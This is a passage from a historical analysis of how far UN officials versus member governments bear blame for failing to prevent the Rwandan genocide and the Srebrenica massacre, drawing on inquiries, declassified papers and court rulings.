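On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The man said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. He also said the militia hoped to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. He offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons if it protected his family.

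Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only on protecting the informant, and admitted that the offer might be a trap. Headquarters told the mission to do nothing until it received clear instructions. Booh Booh then reported that the politician who had arranged the contact trusted the informant completely, and that Dallaire would call off the raid at any sign of undue risk.

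Headquarters still refused. In a cable in Annan's name, signed by Riza, it said the raid went beyond the mandate and the overriding concern was to avoid "the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". It told Booh Booh and Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to assume he knew nothing of the militia's activities. Before seeing him, they were to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States and ask them to press him too.

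The ambassadors said they were seriously concerned and would consult their capitals. Habyarimana denied all knowledge and promised to investigate, while the head of his party reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster. Headquarters had wanted the president to report back within 48 hours, and had stated in its instructions that the UN would have to tell the Security Council about the militia if violence broke out in Kigali. By early February Habyarimana had not reported back, and Booh Booh was describing nightly grenade attacks and ethnic killings. The Secretariat still did not tell the Council about the informant's warning.

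The refusal of the raid is hard to blame on culture alone, because the Council had deliberately weakened the mission's role in disarmament. The Carlsson inquiry saw no reason to criticize the officials' reading of the mandate, but found it "incomprehensible" that they had not followed up the warning more forcefully. It argued that if the mandate ruled out raids, they should have told the Council that this was a dangerous weakness. It also found that Annan and Riza had not briefed Boutros-Ghali on the cable.

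No government is known to have asked for this silence. A belief that peacekeepers must work with both parties would help explain it, as would the decision to treat Habyarimana as an innocent partner a week after Dallaire had complained to him about weapons going to his supporters. But officials may also have feared that bad news would lead the Council to close the mission, since the Council had just made its support conditional on progress in the peace talks.

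Rwanda's government had taken an elected seat on the Council that month. Both Secretariat officials and Council members told the Carlsson inquiry that Rwanda's presence limited what the staff felt able to report. But that can't excuse the staff for not telling the Council about the cable, because they had already given its main points to Rwanda's president.

Because of the Secretariat's silence, elected members such as New Zealand did not know about the warning, but the United States and France already did. Belgium, which had no seat on the Council, wrote to Boutros-Ghali in February to ask for a stronger mandate. The inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat or the other interested governments gave this request serious attention. Dallaire also kept asking for permission to seize the weapons, and headquarters kept replying that public security was the Rwandan authorities' job. The officials'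 conduct in these months is some of the best evidence for blaming bureaucratic culture. The evidence that their conduct changed the outcome is weaker, because the United States and France had been warned and did not push for a stronger mission.

### What the Secretariat told the Council in April

On 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity remains disputed shot down Habyarimana's plane. Roadblocks went up within the hour. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers, much as the informant had warned.

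Michael Barnett, whose work with Finnemore supplied the general theory, covered Rwanda at the time as a political officer at the US mission to the UN. In his book *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argues that ignorance and incompetence do not explain UN officials' failure to act. According to Vladeck's review in *Recent Publications* (2003), Barnett argues that the Secretariat consciously described events as "chaos" and "civil war" and withheld information that pointed to something else. This gave governments that opposed intervention a respectable reason to do nothing, because peacekeepers were supposed to stay out of civil wars.

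Barnett thinks that most of these officials were decent people who believed they were doing right. They gave more weight to the UN's principles and the danger of another failed mission than to the people in Rwanda. After American soldiers died in Somalia in October 1993, officials and governments became wary of any mission that might drift into fighting. Barnett finds this reluctance in the Security Council as well as the Secretariat. If diplomats from national governments shared the peacekeeping culture, its influence on the outcome does not show that the staff were to blame.

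Several people who sat on the Council support the charge that it received poor information. Colin Keating of New Zealand, the Council's president in April 1994, told the Council in 2014 that for several weeks the Secretariat had described the killings as a return to civil war, and that it had "concealed" the January cable (*Statement of Former New Zealand Ambassador to the UN Amb. Colin Keating*, 2014). Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, recalled at the 2014 conference that for the first week he and others knew nothing of what was happening. Some elected members learned more from aid organizations than from the UN.

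It is less certain whether officials held back a clear request for reinforcements. At the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's conference, Barnett said Dallaire had sent fairly clear recommendations for more troops, while Boutros-Ghali's representative kept telling the Council that the commander could not offer options in the chaos. David Hannay, the British ambassador, agreed that the recommendations never reached the Council, as far as he knew. Dallaire said headquarters had rejected his request almost immediately.

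However, the cable that the transcript cites for Dallaire's proposal dates from 5 May, two weeks after the Council's vote. In *Declassified Documents Shed Light on the Effect of UN Decision to Withdraw*, Fisher quotes a cable of 17 April which said that the mission should either get more resources or start to thin out. Dallaire may have asked more plainly by telephone, but officials kept few notes of their calls. The written record suggests that the Council missed an argument for reinforcement, but perhaps not a clear request for it.

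Barnett himself suggested to the conference that the Secretariat may have been overwhelmed, had no good options from the field, or kept quiet to discourage intervention. Hannay blamed Boutros-Ghali's travels and his insistence on controlling everything, which he thought had inhibited the peacekeeping department. The Carlsson inquiry also faulted Boutros-Ghali's practice of having a personal representative brief the Council on every subject, while the staff who worked on Rwanda were normally not in the room. A secretariat with quite different beliefs could have failed in the same way.

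One cable also suggests that the officials were less rigid about neutrality than the cultural explanation implies. On 9 April headquarters told Dallaire to help French and Belgian forces evacuate foreigners. It asked him not to compromise his impartiality or exceed his mandate, but gave him discretion to do so if the evacuation required it, short of combat. In January the same department had treated the mandate as a firm limit. Officials could evidently relax that limit when powerful governments wanted them to, which fits an explanation based on state control better than one based on bureaucratic habit.

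### What governments had already decided

The order of events matters here, because reports from the Secretariat can't have caused decisions that governments had already made.

| April 1994 | Secretariat | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Belgium asks for a wider mandate, but several permanent members say the Council won't turn the mission into an enforcement operation |
| 9 | Headquarters warns its mission that withdrawal may become necessary | A White House official proposes ending the mission |
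| 12–13 | Boutros-Ghali says the mission will become "untenable" unless Belgium stays or another well-equipped contingent replaces it | Belgium decides to leave and lobbies for a complete withdrawal, while Nigeria proposes a stronger force |
| 14 | Riza gives the Council two options: keep the force without the Belgians for three weeks, or cut it at once | The US mission to the UN doubts it has the votes to end UNAMIR |
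| 15 | | The United States calls for full withdrawal, then says it could accept a small force |
| 19–20 | Officials add reinforcement as a third option | |
| 21 | | The Council votes unanimously to cut the force to about 270 |

Richard Clarke, the White House official who handled peacekeeping at the National Security Council, argued in an email of 9 April that the United States was always talking about closing UN missions that didn't work, and that few were failing as clearly as the one in Rwanda. The email is among the papers in the National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015). The previous September, Clarke had hinted that Washington might use Rwanda to show that it could refuse a new mission. Washington accepted UNAMIR mainly because France would keep troops in Somalia in return.

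Before these papers appeared, the usual account was that Washington had backed a Belgian request to withdraw. The emails show that the White House already wanted to end the mission three days before Belgium decided to leave. Belgium had first asked for a stronger mandate, but its ambassador's report of 8 April shows that permanent members turned the idea down. The Secretariat had not yet put any options to the Council.

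But the Secretariat raised the possibility of withdrawal on the same day as Clarke, so it was not simply following orders. According to an American intelligence report of 11 April, a senior UN official had privately told Belgian, French and US officials that Boutros-Ghali thought the force must leave unless there was an effective ceasefire. *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs, 2014) reports that Boutros-Ghali told his aides on 13 April that UNAMIR would have to go, but suggested the next day that it stay without the Belgians.

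David Scheffer, who worked on the issue for the US government, said that Boutros-Ghali's letter of 13 April was "extremely influential" in shaping the American instructions two days later. The letter can't have created a preference that Clarke had expressed on 9 April, but it probably made that preference easier to defend.

The call for full withdrawal failed because other members resisted. Hannay told the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, that the UN could not abandon the people Dallaire was protecting. Albright later wrote that the debate led by the Nigerian ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, had convinced her that her side was wrong. She telephoned Washington and got her instructions changed. The United States would now accept a small force, but according to Keating, its negotiators would agree only to 270. Dallaire remembers the number coming from Boutros-Ghali, so the Secretariat may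 have helped choose it.

Hannay maintains that the Council merely recognized the departure of the Belgian and Bangladeshi troops. But the force had 2,539 members in late March, of whom 440 were Belgian and 942 Bangladeshi, so more than 1,100 would have remained without them. Ghana had over 800 soldiers in Rwanda, and their commander said they had shown no sign of wanting to leave.

The Council had Boutros-Ghali's report, with all three options, when it met on the night of 21 April. In the official record, *3368th Meeting* (UN Security Council, 1994), Nigeria called reinforcement unfeasible because nobody could raise such a force immediately, and rejected withdrawal as defeatist. It accepted the cut "reluctantly". Djibouti warned that the smaller force might indirectly prolong the violence, but preferred it to none. Nigeria had first asked for a stronger force, so its vote for a weaker one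 is poor evidence of what it wanted.

### How inquiries and reviewers divided the blame

The Carlsson inquiry held the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Security Council, UNAMIR and the wider membership responsible, but for different things. It called the lack of resources and will the "overriding failure", which is mainly a charge against governments. It blamed the Council for cutting the force and criticized Belgium's campaign to remove it altogether. It blamed the original mandate's limits first on the Secretariat, for misreading the peace process and recommending too few troops, and then on the states that had pressed for a smaller force.

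The inquiry also held the Secretariat primarily responsible for the UN's weak political analysis, and thought Boutros-Ghali could have argued harder for reinforcement. It said that officials in New York, the leaders of the mission and the members of the Council had all made the mistake of treating a genocide as a broken ceasefire. The inquiry had some reason to be gentle with Annan, who was Secretary-General by 1999 and had appointed it, but it named him in its account of the January mistakes.

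The inquiry mostly assigned responsibility without estimating how much each failure changed the outcome. Its conclusion that the whole UN system failed could therefore be true even if only a few of those failures changed the outcome.

*Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002) reviews Barnett's book together with Bruce Jones's *Peacemaking in Rwanda* and Linda Melvern's *A People Betrayed*. It argues that the three books together make a fairly convincing case that the UN was responsible for failing to stop the killing. It also calls them a "devastating indictment" of powerful states, especially the United States, for not giving the UN the means to succeed. Kolodziej (2000), in *The Great Powers and Genocide*, puts more of the fault on those states and accuses them of "willful inaction".

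Barnett's remedy was for officials to rely more on their private morality. Vladeck objects that this offers little guidance on how to change the institution. The remedy also assumes that a braver official could have obtained a different decision.

### Would fuller reporting have changed the vote?

Keating, one of the Secretariat's harshest critics, thinks it could not have produced a larger force in April. He says it was "absolutely clear" from the negotiations that a resolution to strengthen UNAMIR would be vetoed. The declassified papers support him. Clarke's email did not depend on the Secretariat's account of a civil war. By 19 April, Human Rights Watch had told White House staff that the peacekeepers were protecting perhaps 25,000 people, who would quickly become victims of genocide if the troops left. One official asked colleagues whether this was true and whether it had been a factor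 in the decision. Two days later the United States voted to cut the force.

Better reporting had a greater chance of preventing the cut. Even without a veto, seven members could have blocked it by denying it nine votes. Keating names five countries that supported, or at least encouraged, New Zealand's efforts to condemn the genocide and reinforce the mission: Nigeria, the Czech Republic, Spain, Argentina and Djibouti. With New Zealand, that makes six. Even Rwanda's representative, who spoke for the regime doing the killing, told the Council that UNAMIR should grow. If the Secretariat had described the massacres plainly and argued for keeping the existing force, one more elected member might have been enough to block the cut.

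Keating feared that a deadlock would end the mission. The Americans told him they could wait a few weeks and let the mission lapse. This seems to have been partly a bluff, since on 5 April the Council had extended the mandate until 29 July, subject to a possible review after six weeks. But the United States had considerable influence over the mission's future, and the governments that supplied the troops could have withdrawn them.

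A larger authorized force would not have stopped the genocide, but it might have protected more people in Kigali. The Ghanaians kept more troops there than the resolution allowed, and Gambari credits them with saving over 5,000 lives. Each additional company could have guarded another stadium, church or hotel. By this reasoning, thousands more people may have died because of the Secretariat's failures in April, even if Washington would not have sent a rescue force whatever the Secretariat reported.

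The following weeks partly test what candour could achieve. On 29 April Boutros-Ghali told the Council that an estimated 200,000 people had died and asked it to consider forceful action. He had stopped presenting the UN mainly as a mediator in a civil war. On 3 May his representative reported that no delegation supported enforcement. The United States and Britain asked for more details, and the Council took until 17 May to authorize 5,500 troops. American amendments then delayed most of the deployment until the Council made further decisions.

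This is strong evidence against the idea that governments refused to act only because officials had misled them. It doesn't show what they would have done in the first week, when UNAMIR still had most of its troops and more of the victims were alive. The Secretary-General abandoned neutrality within about three weeks, which counts against a very rigid version of the culture explanation, although by then it was too late for most of the people in danger.

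### What could troops have achieved?

Governments were even slower to supply the troops than to authorize them. On 25 July, more than two months after the resolution, UNAMIR had 550 soldiers, a tenth of its authorized strength. By then the RPF had defeated the government and ended the genocide. Boutros-Ghali had written to African leaders, and a few offered soldiers if somebody else would pay for and equip them. Fisher reports that the reinforcements did not arrive until mid-August. No change in the Secretariat's beliefs could have supplied the missing troops.

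Some governments could move quickly when they wanted to. Within days of the plane crash, France, Belgium and Italy sent troops to evacuate foreigners, and the United States organized its own evacuation. The peacekeeping department had spent over a month looking for troops when France offered in June to lead an intervention in south-western Rwanda. France soon had thousands of soldiers there. Keating concludes that the world had the capacity to intervene but lacked the political will. That is probably right about soldiers and aircraft, but it doesn't establish how many people a rescue force could have saved.

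The Carlsson inquiry thought that 2,500 troops "should have been able to stop or at least limit" the first massacres. It evidently assumed a better force than the one Dallaire commanded. Some of his troops lacked training and basic supplies, and the Bangladeshi contingent soon stopped obeying his orders. Dallaire has said that 5,000 well-armed soldiers could have reduced the scale of the genocide.

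The political scientist Alan Kuperman was much less optimistic. In *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000), he argued that President Clinton could not have known that the genocide was nationwide until about 20 April, when perhaps half of the Tutsi victims were already dead. Flying a large force and its equipment into a small, landlocked country would then have taken weeks. Even then, Kuperman estimated, an intervention with about 13,500 troops could have saved some 125,000 Tutsi, roughly a quarter of those he believed had died.

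His critics dispute the date and the need for so many troops. Alison Des Forges, a historian at Human Rights Watch, replied that Western officials had known early that the killers were targeting Tutsi. She also argued that the organizers depended on a chain of command that ran from Kigali through the army and local officials. A smaller force that acted in Kigali in the first days might therefore have stopped the killing from spreading, without occupying the whole country. The evacuation showed that troops could reach Kigali in time, but they had gone to collect foreigners, and nobody tested whether they could have broken the organizers' control.

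Kuperman thought that reinforcing UNAMIR months before the killing began might have prevented the genocide, which makes the earlier decisions more important. During that period, governments insisted on a small mission and staff asked for fewer troops than their commander wanted. Dallaire's warning might then have given New Zealand and other elected members a reason to demand more. They would still have needed the consent of the United States, which had the same warning and wanted to keep the mission small.

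## Srebrenica, 1995: neutrality, troop numbers and air power

The Secretariat cut its troop request for Rwanda before the Security Council saw it, but for Bosnia it told governments the full number and they turned it down, so their refusal is on record. Historians of Srebrenica also have evidence that UN officials and commanders held back from using the NATO aircraft that governments had given them.

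### A safe area without the troops to defend it

After Bosnia became independent from Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces seized much of the east of the country and drove out Bosniaks, many of whom fled to Srebrenica. In March 1993 the UN's commander in Bosnia, the French general Philippe Morillon, told the people of the besieged town that they were under UN protection. The UN Security Council declared Srebrenica a "safe area" in April and added five other places in May. *De val van Srebrenica* (2016), a survey by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war and genocide studies, explains that the Council avoided the term "safe haven" because it would have guaranteed full protection, and there were no troops to provide it. International law did not define a safe area.

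In the *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), Kofi Annan used UN files to reconstruct the safe-area policy. In a June 1993 resolution, the Security Council told the UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR) to "deter attacks" on the safe areas, but it tied the use of force to self-defence and left out the words "protect" and "defend". Members who voted for the resolution disagreed about what it meant. Russia's representative said UN forces would now stop any attack, while the American representative said her government had "no illusions". Venezuela abstained, partly because its representative doubted that the Council would provide the means to carry it out.

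The Secretariat told the resolution's sponsors (Britain, France, Russia, Spain and the United States) that the policy would need about 32,000 more troops. The British ambassador objected strongly and preferred a "light option" of about 5,000. The Secretariat then informed UNPROFOR that none of the sponsors would send more troops.

On 14 June, Boutros-Ghali gave the Council the force commander's estimate that "deterrence through strength" would require about 34,000 additional troops. He said the UN could start with about 7,600, but warned that this force could not guarantee the defence of the safe areas and would rely on the threat of air attack. The Council chose the smaller force, which was 22% of the estimate and included no extra troops for Srebrenica.

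The order of events favours the explanation that blames member states, because Boutros-Ghali offered the smaller force only after the sponsors had rejected the larger one. But his officials also came to believe in the smaller force. They told UNPROFOR that deterrence would come mainly from its mere presence, and cited Srebrenica as a place where this had worked.

Jenonne Walker, who had worked at the White House, told a 2015 conference in The Hague that American officials had thought it foolish to declare a safe area that nobody intended to keep safe. But she said they had no credibility because they would not send soldiers themselves. Her remarks appear in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), a record of the conference, where former officials discussed declassified papers.

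Few governments wanted to send troops to Srebrenica. The Netherlands agreed to replace a Canadian unit there in early 1994, after Boutros-Ghali gave what Dutch ministers took to be a promise of air support. NIOD concluded that he had made no firm promise, though the Dutch would not have sent the battalion without believing he had.

By the summer of 1995 the battalion, known as Dutchbat, could barely function. The Bosnian Serbs were blocking its fresh food and fuel, so it patrolled on foot. They had also stopped about 150 soldiers from returning from leave. Dutchbat had roughly 150 fighting men left to face some 2,000 attackers with tanks and artillery.

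### The bombing in May and the hostages

The UN distinguished between two uses of aircraft. Close air support meant attacking forces that were threatening UN troops or a safe area. Air strikes were broader attacks meant to destroy one side's military capacity. The UN and NATO both had to consent to either use, an arrangement known as the "dual key".

On 25 and 26 May 1995, after the Bosnian Serbs had ignored an ultimatum about heavy weapons around Sarajevo, NATO bombed ammunition bunkers near their headquarters at Pale. The Bosnian Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, killing 71 people in the town of Tuzla, and taking several hundred UN personnel hostage. They handcuffed some of the hostages to possible targets and showed them on television.

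The British general Rupert Smith, who commanded UN troops in Bosnia, had telephoned the governments that supplied those troops to warn them of this risk. He recalled at The Hague that they told him to go ahead and bomb, but that "two bombings later, they were not ok." His superior, the French general Bernard Janvier, commanded all UN troops in the former Yugoslavia from Zagreb, in Croatia. On 29 May, Janvier issued a directive that made the mandate "secondary to the security of UN personnel".

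The UN's leaders also asked the Council to change the mission. On 24 May, Janvier proposed withdrawing the battalions from the eastern safe areas and leaving only observers, but no member supported him. A week later Boutros-Ghali set out four options, ranging from withdrawal to greater use of force, and recommended a smaller mandate that would allow force only in self-defence. The Council was divided and did not respond.

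Srebrenica is good evidence for blaming the terms of delegation. The Council had told UNPROFOR to deter an army but gave it too few soldiers to resist one, and when the staff pointed this out, the Council neither supplied more troops nor reduced the task. But in this case blaming the terms of delegation is hard to separate from blaming member states, because the Council's members knew about the contradiction when they voted for the mandate and when they later left it unchanged.

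### Six days in July

The Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica on 6 July. A request for close air support from Dutchbat's commander, Thom Karremans, had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's civilian chief in the former Yugoslavia, had the authority to approve it. Boutros-Ghali kept authority over air strikes. He offered it to Akashi on 11 July, but Akashi declined.

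| July 1995 | The attack | The response to requests for air support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Serb tanks fire on a Dutch observation post | Tuzla approves, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo discourages the request and officers in Zagreb agree with him |
| 8 | Serb soldiers take the post | The chief of staff discourages a second request and prefers to withdraw the post's crew |
| 9 | Serb forces come within a kilometre of the town | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a formal request, and Akashi and Janvier threaten to use aircraft if the Serbs attack a new Dutch "blocking position" |
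| 10 | Serb infantry advance in the evening | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, but Janvier decides to wait for morning |
| 11 | Serb forces resume the attack at about 11:00 and enter the town | Akashi approves at 12:17, and NATO aircraft drop two bombs at about 14:40 |

The chief of staff in Sarajevo, Kees Nicolai, was Dutch, and so were the officers in Zagreb who agreed with him on 6 July. Nicolai later explained that Janvier would allow air power only as a last resort, after Dutchbat had used its own weapons. This suggests that Nicolai was applying UN policy, and no evidence shows that the Dutch government told him to refuse air power. Dutchbat's soldiers shot over the attackers' heads and never fired directly at them.

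Janvier's delay on the evening of 10 July had some practical justification. It was dark, and he feared hitting the wrong people. Karremans also reported that he could hold his position and that aircraft would not be useful until morning. The Dutch government had told Janvier, when he asked, that it would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against captured Dutch soldiers.

The next morning Dutchbat sat in its bunkers expecting massive air strikes, while headquarters waited for news that the attack had resumed. NATO's aircraft had been in the air since 6:00 and had to go back to Italy to refuel. A request from Dutchbat also seems to have been held up in Tuzla, but accounts differ on whether it was incomplete, on the wrong form or delayed by a broken fax line. All of these mistakes can be explained without neutrality or the interests of the great powers.

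After the two bombs fell, the Bosnian Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi to ask him to stop the air attack, and Akashi did.

More than 20,000 people, mostly women and children, fled to the Dutch base at Potočari, north of the town. Some 15,000 men tried to escape through the hills. Bosnian Serb forces separated the men and boys at Potočari from their families, captured thousands more in the hills, and killed about 8,000 over the following days. The UN's war crimes tribunal later ruled the killings genocide. Annan thought Dutchbat might have saved some lives if it had immediately reported the "sinister indications" its soldiers saw.

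Bombing the Bosnian Serb tanks on 6 or 8 July, when Dutchbat's first requests for air support were refused, might have kept Bosnian Serb forces out of the town. Captured orders show that on 2 July their command planned only to shrink the safe area to its urban core. On 9 July, after meeting little resistance, it decided to take the town. In August an aide to the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, told the Bosnian Serb assembly that they had gone in because they expected no immediate international reaction.

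However, NIOD thought it far from certain that forceful action would have produced a better result or fewer deaths. Earlier attacks on the safe areas of Bihać and Goražde had shown how hard it was to defend such terrain from the air. By the evening of 9 July, the Serbs also held 30 Dutch soldiers, which made any later use of aircraft more dangerous. The best opportunity was therefore on the first day, when the request got no further than staff officers.

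### How far neutrality explains the restraint

Akashi's cautious approach had worked fairly well in Cambodia in 1992 and 1993, but it was a poor guide to Bosnia. When Khmer Rouge guerrillas stopped his convoy with a bamboo pole across the road, he turned back. When they would not disarm, he refused to fight them and held elections without them, and about 90% of registered voters took part. But all the main parties in Cambodia had signed a peace agreement, and the Khmer Rouge, though they were breaking it, did not stop the vote. The Bosnian Serbs wanted the land the safe areas stood on, and one of their aims was to remove the people living there.

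On several occasions Akashi and his colleagues were more cautious than governments required, which supports the culture explanation. Akashi refused when Smith asked for air strikes on 8 May, after a mortar round had killed eleven people near Sarajevo. The hostage crisis began more than two weeks later, so it cannot explain his refusal, although the Serbs had taken hostages before. Later that month, several Council members complained that the UN's leaders seemed opposed to air power on principle.

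Boutros-Ghali gave them some reason to think so. In his report of 30 May he argued that the mandate allowed force only in self-defence, although the Secretariat's earlier directives had also allowed air power in response to bombardments of the safe areas. He then went beyond legal and practical arguments and called for "the rejection of a culture of death" through non-military methods.

In June, France and Britain prepared a heavily armed "rapid reaction force" to strengthen UNPROFOR. Smith wanted it to open supply routes to the safe areas, including Srebrenica. Akashi and Janvier wanted to use it only for self-defence, and Akashi even thought its name too confrontational and preferred "theatre reserve". Here the staff were arguing to limit the use of extra military power that governments were offering. However, the force was still not ready in July because the Bosniak-Croat authorities had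 restricted its deployment.

Smith, Akashi and Janvier all worked under the same mandate for the same Council, so Smith's disagreement with the other two makes it harder to attribute their caution to governments alone. At a meeting on 9 June, Smith said that the Serbs no longer saw the UN as peacekeepers and that the UN would have to be prepared to fight. Janvier replied that the UN could never impose its will on the Serbs. Barnett and Finnemore's idea of clashing cultures fits this disagreement well, but Janvier was also making a claim about military strength, and with the troops he had, he was probably right.

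The same attachment to neutrality may have affected what the Council heard. On 10 July Boutros-Ghali's representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan, told members that Bosniaks had fired on a Dutch vehicle, but the shot had come from the Serbs. Dutchbat had made the original mistake and corrected it at 13:00. A Council member asked for the story to be checked, but nobody seems to have done so. Gharekhan also said that Dutchbat had not yet requested close air support. Annan attributed some of the errors to poor reporting from the field, but thought others might reflect a tendency to assume that both sides were equally at fault. He doubted that accurate briefings would have changed much, because many Council members had their own sources.

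According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, UN officials feared that gathering intelligence would compromise the UN's neutrality, so they relied on governments to warn them of an attack and received no warning. NIOD later searched Dutch and foreign archives for signs that Western intelligence services had known of a definite plan to capture Srebrenica. It found many contradictory reports but no sign of such knowledge.

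In the UN's 1999 report, Annan blamed some of the organization's errors on "a philosophy of impartiality and non-violence wholly unsuited to the conflict in Bosnia". He wrote that he and other officials had been "deeply reluctant" to use air power because they feared that bombing would make the UN a party to the war, that they might be unable to stop once they had started, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid, and that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. The fears of joining the war and disrupting aid depended partly on what officials thought a UN mission was for. The hostage crisis had shown that the fear of retaliation was realistic whatever they believed.

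Annan's confession is strong evidence of what senior staff believed, because he had little to gain by inventing it. It is weaker evidence of what caused the massacre, because a Secretary-General has reasons to avoid blaming governments. But Annan did criticize governments too, writing that the UN's errors of judgment must not distract from "the more fundamental mistakes", above all the Council's creation of safe areas without either the consent of the warring parties or a credible deterrent.

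In *The United Nations and genocide*, Ross, a former British diplomat, explains why it is so hard to separate these influences. He spent more than four years in Britain's delegation to the Security Council and says he saw powerful countries quickly punish officials who offended them. He also thinks that UN officials too often try to be even-handed when the blame is clear, and sometimes bend the facts to suit diplomacy. Officials who had learned to avoid offending powerful countries might sincerely believe they were being impartial.

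The fall of Žepa, a smaller safe area nearby, shows the limits of blaming beliefs and bad information. The Serbs publicly announced their plans before advancing, and took it about two weeks after Srebrenica. Annan concluded that the world lacked the capacity to do anything but accept the result. Yet at the end of August, NATO began a large bombing campaign with the UN's consent, which helped end the war. By then governments had agreed on a tougher policy, peacekeepers were less exposed to capture, and Smith had a larger say in when to bomb. Because these changes all came within a few weeks, we cannot tell how much any one of them would have achieved in July.

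### Did three governments secretly stop the bombing?

Declassified American papers revived an old suspicion that the United States, Britain and France had secretly agreed to hold back air power before Srebrenica fell. On 27 May 1995, two days after the bombing near Pale began, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jacques Chirac and the British prime minister, John Major, discussed the hostage crisis by telephone. Clinton's senior advisers met at the White House the next day. In a memorandum of 29 May, his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, recorded that they would privately accept a pause in air strikes but "make no public statement to that effect", and Clinton approved it.

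Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister in 1995, complained at The Hague in 2015 that nobody had told his government, although its soldiers were in Srebrenica. His defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, pointed to a letter of 2 June in which Janvier told Smith to avoid any action, including the use of air power, that might lead to a confrontation with the Serbs. In a cable about talks with the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, Akashi also reported that Chirac claimed to have Clinton's agreement not to carry out air strikes that Chirac opposed. That claim is weaker evidence, because Akashi had it second-hand from Milošević, who had his own reasons for repeating it.

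In 2016 NIOD examined these papers at the Dutch government's request and found no evidence of a secret decision that explained the lack of air support in July. It argued that UN officials had already suspended air strikes on 26 May, before the leaders spoke, and that Washington had only accepted the suspension. The pause did not cover close air support, which the UN did eventually approve for Srebrenica. Nobody had ruled out air strikes permanently, and anyone could see that no third round of strikes had followed the second.

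The disagreement is smaller than it looks. There was a pause, and the American government chose not to announce that it had agreed to one. But the timing makes it unlikely that the three leaders imposed the pause on an unwilling UN. When the first hostages were taken, the Secretariat itself advised Akashi against further strikes unless a major violation left him no choice. Officials and governments seem to have reached the same conclusion within about two days.

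NIOD's distinction between air strikes and close air support is formally correct but mattered less in practice. UN guidance after the hostage crisis made both a last resort, and Nicolai cited Janvier's strict conditions as his reason for discouraging the request of 6 July. A pause that officially applied only to air strikes may therefore also have made close air support harder to get. To show that the three governments intended this, a historian would need the records of the leaders' calls, which were still classified at the time of the 2015 conference. NIOD advised against continuing its research until the main parties opened all their files.

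Janvier has also been accused of promising Mladić, when they met on 4 June, an end to air strikes in return for the hostages. Both men's notes show that Mladić asked for this, but neither records a promise. The Serbs had begun releasing hostages two days earlier. The UN, NIOD and a French parliamentary inquiry found no proof of a deal.

The evidence against governments in the years before the attack is stronger for Srebrenica than for Rwanda, because they openly refused to provide the troops. The evidence against UN officials and commanders during the attack is also stronger. Governments had made aircraft available to the UN, and its officials and commanders could have requested them on 6 July without another Council vote. Serb records give some reason to think that air power would have changed the outcome, whereas in Rwanda a more forthright Secretariat would probably have faced an American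 veto. Bureaucratic culture is therefore a more convincing explanation for the decisions about air power at Srebrenica than for the shortage of troops, though fear for the hostages would have restrained even officials with no attachment to neutrality.

### What the courts decided

In 2007 the Mothers of Srebrenica, an association of survivors and relatives of the dead, sued the UN and the Dutch state in the Dutch courts. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that the UN was immune from suit under its Charter and a 1946 convention, even in a case about genocide. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the association's complaint against this ruling in 2013. Neither court decided whether the UN had done anything wrong.

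To hold the Dutch state responsible, the relatives had to show that Dutchbat's conduct was attributable to it and not only to the UN. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had addressed this problem in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. In *Responsibility as Opportunism*, Klabbers (2022) explains that under these articles an organization is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Where a state lends troops to an organization, Article 7 attributes their conduct to the organization if it has "effective control" over that conduct.

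In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court applied these rules to the deaths of three men: Rizo Mustafić, an electrician for Dutchbat, and the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter. Dutchbat had made Mustafić and Nuhanović's brother leave its base, and the father had gone with his son. The court held the Netherlands responsible because its government had effective control over the evacuation. After the town fell, senior Dutch officers had gone to Zagreb and settled the withdrawal with Janvier. The judges accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both a state and the UN, so they did not need to decide whether the UN also had control.

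In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ended the Mothers of Srebrenica case with a narrower ruling than the relatives had wanted. It held the state liable only in the case of about 350 men who had been inside the Dutch base, because Dutchbat had not given them the choice to stay when the other refugees left on 13 July. The court attributed Dutchbat's conduct before the late evening of 11 July to the UN, so the state was not liable for how the town was defended.

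The judges then had to decide what difference the choice to stay would have made. The men might well have died anyway, so their families would have received nothing if they had needed to prove that the men would probably have survived. Dutch law instead lets courts award damages for a lost chance. In 2017 an appeal court had put the men's chance of survival at 30%. The Supreme Court thought this too high, because the Serbs would probably have found the men and forced them out, and the lightly armed Dutch could expect little help. It called the chance small but not negligible and set it at 10%, so the state had to pay 10% of the families' losses.

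The 10% is the court's estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if Dutchbat had let them stay. It is not a share of the blame for the massacre, so the other 90% can't be assigned to the UN or the great powers. If all 350 men had stayed, a 10% chance of survival would mean about 35 lives saved on average, or roughly 0.4% of the 8,000 dead. This is the estimated effect of only one decision, made after the town had fallen. No court estimated the effect of sending 34,000 troops in 1993 or of bombing the tanks on 6 July.

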